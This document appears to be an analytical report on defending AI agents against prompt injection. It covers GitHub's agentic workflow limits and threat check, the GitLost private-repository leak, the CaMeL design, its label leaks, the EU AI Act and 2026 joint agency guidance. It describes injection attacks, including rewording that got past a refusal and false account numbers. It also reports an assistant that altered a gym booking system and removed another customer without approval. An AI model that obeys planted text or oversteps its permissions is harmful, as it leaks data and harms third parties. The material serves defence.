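Suppose a project's maintainers let their triage agent post at most five comments and open at most three pull requests per run. A colleague who reads the settings can work out that there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible combinations of comment and pull request counts, from none of either to five comments and three pull requests. The colleague also knows that the agent can't merge code, delete an issue or change another repository.

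The settings don't determine which of the 24 outcomes will occur, or what the comments and pull requests will contain. On most days the agent might post one helpful comment. After reading a hostile issue, it might post five comments telling users to install a harmful package and open three pull requests that each hide a weakness in the code. Both runs stay within the limits. GitHub's specification lists plausible but inappropriate content within the configured limits as a remaining risk, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

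A person can still catch a bad pull request before merging it, but a comment is public as soon as the job posts it.

The limits also apply to each run separately. If every new issue starts a run, a stranger who opens 100 issues could cause 500 comments and 300 pull requests. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* describes a setting that also caps the number of runs, for example at five an hour. The stranger could then cause at most 25 comments and 15 pull requests an hour, or 360 pull requests a day. That is still a lot of unwanted work, and the stranger's issues would use up runs that real users needed.

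Maintainers can preview an agent's proposals in "staged" mode, where the jobs print every title, text and label but change nothing. GitHub recommends this mode for testing new workflows. It offers less assurance than a saved Terraform plan, because the agent starts afresh in the next live run and may propose something else.

These protections depend on the settings. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that maintainers add. A reviewer should look for these first, because either can bypass the filters.

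### What the system logs

GitHub logs activity wherever information passes from one part of the system to another.

| Place | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Firewall | Network activity and its destinations |
| Program that holds the model key | Details about each request to the model and each response |
| Tool gateway and tools | The agent's tool calls |
| Agent's container | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |
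| End of the agent's job | Instructions, proposed changes, edits to code, use of the model and timing |
| Threat check | The verdict and the reasons for it |
| Jobs that write | A summary of what they did |

By default, every comment, issue and pull request that the system creates also ends with a link to the run that produced it, so someone who finds a strange comment can go straight to the logs. Before the run stores its files, another step searches them for known secret values and replaces all but the first three characters of each with asterisks.

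The logs keep the agent's proposals separate from what took effect, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder does. But a list of tool calls with details about the model's requests may not include the full text investigators would need to rerun a decision.

### A threat check that reads the same text

The threat check is itself a language model. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the model reads the workflow's instructions, the proposed changes and the edits to the code, and checks for signs of prompt injection, a leaked secret or malicious code. Signs of any one of these block all the changes, as does a technical failure of the check.

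The check also reads untrusted text, because a stranger's text may have shaped everything the agent wrote. That text may deceive the check, but the design limits the damage because the check can only pass or block the agent's output. The filters on type, number and content still apply, so the agent can't open a fourth pull request.

But the check may miss the same attacks that deceive the agent, since by default both use the same AI engine. Suppose planted text deceives the agent in 10% of attempts, and the check misses 10% of attacks. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of attempts get through, but if the same texts deceive both, up to 10% do, which is the rate without a check. Anthropic's permission check reduces this problem by withholding the agent's explanations from the model that does the checking. GitHub's users can choose a different engine for the check, add ordinary scanners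 that search for passwords or known weaknesses, or turn off the model and use only scanners. They can also turn off the check completely.

### The GitLost report

Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma in July 2026, describes an attack on a workflow that ran on this system. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and text and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. In a public repository, the researchers opened an issue that looked like a colleague's routine request. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. The model had refused some versions of the request, but a small change in wording got past the refusal.

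The limits on writing could not prevent the leak, because the agent posted only one comment, as it was supposed to do. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to publish. A triage agent with a comment tool is designed to read strangers' text and publish replies, so its maintainers have to control its access to private data.

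Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that the researchers used their own repositories and describes the workflow as over-permissioned. That description seems fair. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and maintainers must supply an additional credential before it can read other private repositories. The agent can then read everything the credential opens unless maintainers also set a list of permitted repositories, so a team that adds a credential for one private library may give the agent access to many others.

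In July, GitHub had not answered a journalist's questions or added the warning that Noma proposed for the documentation, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had not published a security advisory or statement.

GitHub offers two controls that bear on such attacks. The first filters content by its author before the agent sees it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that this is useful because most agents give every comment the same weight, whoever wrote it. In public repositories, the default setting admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. But a triage agent is meant to read strangers' reports, so its maintainers have to lower the threshold or ask a trusted person to approve issues one at a time.

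The other control restricts where the agent can send information it has read. GitHub derives the rule from the list of repositories the agent may read. If the list names particular repositories, the output tools accept only data with matching labels. If it is set to "all", which is the default, they accept everything, and the rule gives no protection. CaMeL uses such labels much more extensively.

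### CaMeL: a program written before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and acts without reading outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its three parts:

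- The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language.
- The reader, another language model, extracts values such as a date or an address from outside text.
- The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the planner's program, calls the tools and stores the reader's answers.

With q for the user's request, x for the outside text, w for the program and v for the extracted values, the design is:

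w ~ π(w | q)

v ~ ρ(v | x)

actions = run(w, v)

Here π is the planner and ρ is the reader. An ordinary agent chooses every action from a context that includes the outside text, x. In CaMeL, the first line does not include x, so the outside text cannot change the program.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier, Hill Ltd, which arrived by email. The planner might write:

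1. mail = newest email from Hill Ltd with "invoice" in the subject
2. account, amount = reader's answer to "Which account should receive the money, and how much is due?"
3. pay(account, amount)

Now suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The reader may return that instruction instead of an account number. The interpreter treats the answer as a value and passes it to the payment tool, which rejects it. The inbox is not forwarded, because none of the three lines forwards email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses agents of this kind with computer-checked definitions and concludes that an injection cannot add a call.

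The text can still change a value. If the email says that Hill Ltd has moved to a new bank and gives the attacker's account number, the program runs as planned and pays the attacker. *SPA* (2026) points out that such an attack needs only a false value in the right place, not an instruction.

### Labels on values

CaMeL addresses this second kind of attack by labeling each value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against rules before every tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the rules as short Python functions and gives an example that blocks an email if it would send a confidential document to someone not permitted to read it.

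The bookkeeper's company could require every account number to come from its own register of suppliers. The attacker's number came from the email, so the interpreter would stop before line 3. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same protection against an attacker who alters a recipient's address. A better plan would take the account number directly from the register and use the reader only to extract the amount.

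The amount is harder to protect. It comes from the emailed invoice, so a rule that rejected all amounts from emails would stop every payment. If someone changes £310 to £3,100, the label stays the same, because it records only that the email supplied the figure, not whether the figure is right. The inflated refund in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was an error of this kind. To guard against such errors, the company could set a ceiling or compare the amount with its own purchase order.

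Untrusted text can also affect which of the planned steps run. If the program pays invoices below £500 and sends larger ones to a manager, a false amount can keep an invoice from reaching the manager. If it pays every invoice it finds, two extra emailed invoices can lead to two extra payments. Chow and colleagues call such attacks "outcome manipulation" and leave them outside the scope of Baya, their system for setting a web agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text. A program with b yes-or-no branches and no loops has at most 2ᵇ sequences of steps. Three branches therefore allow at most eight, which a person or another program can examine, whereas an ordinary agent with ten tools and up to eight calls has more than 111 million.

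### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the set of tests that Kekatos and colleagues used, gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated applications and plants attacks in the material they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a modest loss of completed tasks and much better security than three simpler defences. Two of those defences change the prompt, for example by marking the outside text or repeating the user's request after it, and the third limits which tools the agent can use.

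*AutoDojo* (2026) repeated the test with five other models and added attacks that a program generates. With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in 58.6% of cases. With CaMeL, neither kind of attack succeeded in more than 7% of cases against any of the five models. When nobody was attacking, the best model's task completion rate was more than 25 percentage points higher than the worst model's.

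Differences in skill matter especially in this design, because the planner has to write a working program without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open an email, notice that the invoice is in an attachment and open that next, but CaMeL's planner has to allow for the attachment in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

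The results probably also make the design look a little better than it is, because AgentDojo's attackers mostly try to make the agent take extra actions, which a fixed program is good at preventing. A test made up of false amounts and misleading facts would be harder. The design also needs a planner and usually a reader for each task, and someone has to write rules for the tools. The labels give little protection if those rules are too loose, and the system keeps stopping or asking for approval if they are too strict.

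### When the next step is in the text

For some tasks, a planner cannot write the program beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes the general case, in which the untrusted data specifies the actions. "Do what the boss's email says" is an extreme example. A more common one appears in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), where a user asks an agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. A planner can write that branch, but a stranger's text then determines whether the calendar changes.

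In such cases, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action. *Adaptive Evaluation* objects that an attacker can also target the user's judgement, and that people tire of approving actions. The objection seems strong, since Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Still, CaMeL can ask about particular values and their sources, which gives the user more information than a bare request to run a command. *Adaptive Evaluation* says the deepest open problem in the area is which of these tasks can be secured.

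When a task needs only a small judgement, designers can restrict the answer. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports which anyone can write. The agent calls a program instead of reading the reports itself. The program gives each report to a new model with no files, tools or network access, and asks the model whether the report describes a fault in one component. The program accepts only three fixed words as answers and passes only the chosen word to the agent. A hostile report can therefore convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the agent, provided that delays and errors reveal nothing more. The report may still be sorted wrongly, but no instruction in it can reach the agent. This protection is lost if the agent also opens the report to check something.

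This would work well for the labels in the labelling job. A reader could choose one of seven, and the agent would never see the issue. The comment is harder because it is free text, and *Adaptive Evaluation* points out that CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

The judgement itself can also be wrong. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) discusses an agent that reviews scientific papers. The agent has to read a paper to assess it, so the paper can sway the verdict. Similarly, describing a minor fault in alarming terms may get it a higher priority. People can be persuaded this way too, and neither a fixed program nor a label can separate such persuasion from honest evidence.

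### Information that escapes the labels

Labels follow values from one step to the next, but a program can also reveal information through the choice it makes. Suppose a user's private notes may mention a takeover, and the program is:

1. reply = "free"
2. if the notes mention a takeover, reply = "busy"
3. send reply to Sam

Neither word comes from the notes, so a simple label would let Sam read both. If Sam knows the program, he can work out from the word whether the notes mention a takeover. The interpreter could label everything it assigns inside the branch as private, which would keep "busy" from Sam. But when the notes don't mention a takeover, line 2 assigns nothing and "free" keeps its open label, so Sam still learns that the notes don't mention one.

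*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap of this kind in CaMeL's labelling and concludes that the design doesn't give a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* likewise finds that labels that ignore branches are not enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel by also labelling values according to the branches they depend on, but that analysis doesn't cover strict mode.

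Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two such leaks against their own system, according to *Adaptive Evaluation*. In one, the attacker causes an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about the data. They also discussed a timing leak, which their implementation reduces. These attacks could expose secrets, since an attacker may collect a little information from each run, but they don't let the attacker add a payment or an email to the program.

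Later designs try to extend the approach. *SPA* applies it to agents that keep information from one request to the next, and warns that a tool's description can mislead the planner before the tool has returned any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with several agents that exchange messages, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* deals with agents that operate a computer. *The LLMbda Calculus* questions whether designers should build in the division between two models, because that division is too rigid for some tasks.

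### What people still have to review

| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the agent reads outside text | Types and numbers of changes, permitted repositories and websites | The program, and the rules for each tool |
| What the text can still affect | Which permitted changes occur, and their content | Values, and which planned steps run |
| Review before the run | The settings, once for all runs | The rules once, and the program for each new request |
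| Review during or after the run | Comments and pull requests | Important values, and text that people will act on |

With GitHub's system, a colleague can approve the settings in a few minutes and know the worst case for every later issue. But the colleague still knows little about any particular run, and someone has to read the pull requests as carefully as before. If the agent opens three a day with 200 changed lines each, the reviewer has 600 lines to read each day, and the limits on type and number don't make those lines easier to check.

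CaMeL gives a reviewer something closer to Terraform's plan, in which a later value can fill a gap but can't add an action. The bookkeeper could see that the program will make one payment and that the email will supply the amount. But Terraform computes its plan by fixed rules, whereas a language model writes CaMeL's program and may misunderstand the request even without an attacker, so someone has to check the program. At half a minute each, checking a hundred programs a day would take 50 minutes, and few bookkeepers read Python. *CaMeLoT* therefore adds rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a program before it runs. A company could use one to require an approval before every payment.

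The burden is smaller for a standing job. The maintainers give a triage agent the same instructions for every issue, so a planner could write the program once, and colleagues could review it in a pull request like any other script. The program might fetch an issue, ask a reader for one of seven labels and attach it. A stranger's issue could not make it open a private repository, because no line of the program does so. If the maintainers wanted it to consult private code, they could use a rule on data labels to keep that code out of public comments. The rule would also block an honest comment that quoted the code, and a person would have to decide whether to publish it.

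## What governments require: the EU AI Act and the 2026 joint guidance

A company that runs a triage agent largely decides what to log and which actions a person must approve. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will limit that freedom for some uses of AI that can seriously affect people. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies published advice that covers far more kinds of agent than the act does, but nobody has to follow it.

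### Which automated changes the act covers

The act's duties on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. The act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions or content. An agent meets this definition, but the act's preamble excludes systems that apply only rules written by people, such as the keyword rule. Some programs with hand-written rules may still count, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, lists "expert systems" among AI technologies, and many of these draw conclusions from rules that people wrote.

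A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The act lists the uses in an annex, and Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. An example of the product route is an AI safety component in a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, but its provider has to document that judgement before releasing the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

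The purpose of the system therefore matters more than how it chooses its next action. Terraform, Dependabot and the programs behind the Cloudflare and AWS outages fall outside the act because they follow fixed rules. Cline's triage agent was an AI system, but sorting bug reports is not a listed use, so the act would not have required a log of its commands even if the duties had already applied.

An agent that changes cloud infrastructure is a harder case, because the list includes safety components of critical infrastructure. Under the July amendment, a system isn't a safety component if it serves only non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation, but it is one if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that resizes a shop's servers wouldn't be a safety component, but one that manages an emergency call centre's servers might be.

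### Logs, retention and oversight

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. The article sets no further logging requirements for most systems, and aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

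The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The act does not require logs for an agent that acts on emails to include the input that led to a result.

Both the provider and the deployer have to keep the logs. The provider develops the system and releases it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both. Article 19 covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the matching duty for deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.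 Banks keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. For other organisations, six months may be too short, because the log may be gone if a customer notices an error after a year.

The phrase "under its control" also matters for agents, because the evidence may be spread across the company, the agent's vendor and the firm that hosts the model. The amended act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider could use this agreement to secure the exact model version for each run, but it would have to ask for it.

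*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so an agent that acts alone needs more of it than a program that only makes suggestions. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

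None of this requires a person to approve each action. The strictest rule concerns biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* also notes an unusual requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. The aim is sensible, but awareness may not help much, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers rejected.

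Companies also need evidence that the oversight took place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* calls for a named reviewer, a list of the events that require this person to step in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart is not enough. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a site hosted by the Commission, distinguishes a record that somebody approved an action from a record of what that person saw at the time. Article 12 of the Act doesn't require either record for most systems.

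### Dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Older guides, including IAPP's, still give the August 2026 date.

If a provider lawfully released a system before the relevant date, the duties begin only when its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers further copies of that design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers of agents may replace the language model several times a year, so when their duties begin will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new model as a significant change of design.

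The EU said the delay was partly due to the late arrival of technical standards. Standards matter because Article 12 is very general. Authorities presume that a provider meets a duty if it follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for that duty.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to support the act directly. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that under the European draft, providers use risk management to identify the events worth logging, and the draft also covers the events deployers need for monitoring.

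On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. That would leave providers less than six months before the first deadline, so a company building an agent now has to choose its log fields before either standard is finished.

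### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents built on language models, whatever their purpose. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK and two American agencies, the NSA and CISA. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance makes recommendations and has no legal force. The agencies describe the material as general and accept no liability if anyone relies on it.

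They sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Risk | The agencies' example |
|---|---|
| Privileges | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked at start-up. An attacker who takes over an add-on can reach customer accounts, billing and refunds. |
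| Behaviour | Someone outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. |
| Structure | Agents that pass tasks to one another overload the system, accept each other's invented results and select a harmful tool. |
| Accountability | Several agents share the work of approving a payment, and nobody can tell which decision caused an error. |

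In the purchasing case, the attacker acts through the agent's own account. Every entry in the audit log may be accurate, but the activity looks legitimate, which delays detection.

The agencies say agents are hard to audit. Besides varying between runs, agents may start further tasks, or other agents, that their operators don't see. Their logs grow very large, and much of the content can be repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight.

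The 2026 joint guidance is more specific than Article 12. Organisations should log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, keep one combined log of exchanges between agents, and prevent agents from writing to the logs. The agencies also want organisations to monitor an agent's reasoning and raise an alert when its stated intentions don't match its behaviour. This seems a good use of the reasoning, because a mismatch between it and the recorded tool calls gives investigators a place to start.

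The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. An agent should not carry out a high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, without prior approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept agreement among several agents, which offers less protection if all of them run on the same model and make the same mistake. Reserving approval for high-impact or irreversible actions keeps the number of requests down.

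Until security practices and tests mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They recommend beginning with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access gradually. For repetitive work, they also recommend considering other solutions, including dropping the task.

At one point the agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the purchasing agent in their example and leaves little need for rules on high-stakes approvals. The two pieces of advice are consistent if the approvals are meant to stop an agent with a low-risk task from going on to do something riskier.

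GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident of this kind from August 2026. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it. A request for approval would have shown the user the removal, but it would have done little to protect the other customer if the user had agreed, because only the gym's own system could reliably refuse the change.

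### A precedent in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators had already written rules for software that acts faster than people can follow. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to test a trading algorithm before they use it or change it substantially, and to introduce it within preset limits, for example on the value of its orders. For each material change to the software, firms must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. They must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once in an emergency. Firms that trade at high frequency must also keep the details of their orders for five years. These rules suit deterministic automation, where a test stays valid until somebody changes the program and each order has a fixed set of fields. The limits and the emergency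 stop also suit AI agents, but testing an agent gives less assurance.

### A customer record changed after an email

Suppose a lender's AI agent reads customers' emails and updates their records. In March it reads a message that appears to come from a customer, Ms Berg, and changes the monthly income on her record from €2,400 to €4,200. The lender then approves a larger loan in her name. In May she complains that she never wrote the email.

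Assessing loan applications is a listed use, so the AI Act's duties would probably apply to this agent after December 2027. The provider might argue that the agent only copies figures into a record, but it would then have to document why this poses no significant risk. If the same agent changed delivery addresses for a shop, the duties would not apply.

The table shows what the lender could learn from its records under each set of rules, assuming it applied the trading rules to its agent by analogy.

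| Question | AI Act | Joint guidance | Trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the agent change the income? | Very probably answered | Answered | Answered |
| What did the email say? | Only if the provider chose to log it | Answered | Not answered |
| Who last changed the agent's software, and who approved that? | Only if the provider chose to log it | Probably answered | Answered |
| Who approved the new income? | Only if the lender required approval and logged it | Answered, if the lender classed the change as high-impact | Not answered |
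| Is the new figure true? | Not answered | Answered, if the lender checked a second source | Not answered |
| Why did the agent accept it? | Not answered | Only in the agent's own words | Not answered |

The second row matters most for Ms Berg. One provider might decide that a false email is an obvious risk and log the full text. Another might log only that a message arrived and a field changed, and both could argue they had complied with Article 12. From the second provider's log, the lender couldn't tell whether the agent had misread an honest email or believed a forged one. Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against tampering, one of the five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for an audit.

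A log alone cannot show who wrote the email. The agencies recommend confirming critical facts against several sources, and in this case a call to the phone number already on file would probably have been enough. A staff member who saw only the old and new income would have had little reason to refuse the change.

Reversal has limits too. The lender can restore the old income in seconds if the log contains it, but by May it may have paid out the loan. Similarly, the emergency stop for trading cancels waiting orders but doesn't undo completed trades. The lender would do better to delay any loan that depends on a recent change by the agent, so that Ms Berg has time to answer a notification.

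### Volume without understanding

One objection to logging duties is that they fill storage without helping anyone understand what happened. The agencies' description of agents' logs supports this. If the lender's agent handles 2,000 emails a day and each run produces 30 entries, six months of logs contain about 11 million entries. The lender could comply with the retention rule by keeping them all and still be unable to say what the email contained.

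A large log can be useful even if nobody reads most of it, provided that it has the right fields. An investigator rarely has to read every entry. Ms Berg's complaint comes with a name and a rough date, so if each entry includes a customer number and a run number, a search brings up the 30 that matter. The agent has to record those entries in March, because nobody can create them in May.

This works less well when nobody has complained, because there is no name or date to search for. To notice a bad change early, the lender needs a few fixed rules that check the log as it grows. One rule could hold any change that raises a customer's recorded income by more than half based only on an email. Ms Berg's recorded income rose by 75%, so this rule would have stopped the change in March. But it would also delay changes for honest customers with a new job, and a forger who knew the threshold could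 stay under it by asking for €3,500.
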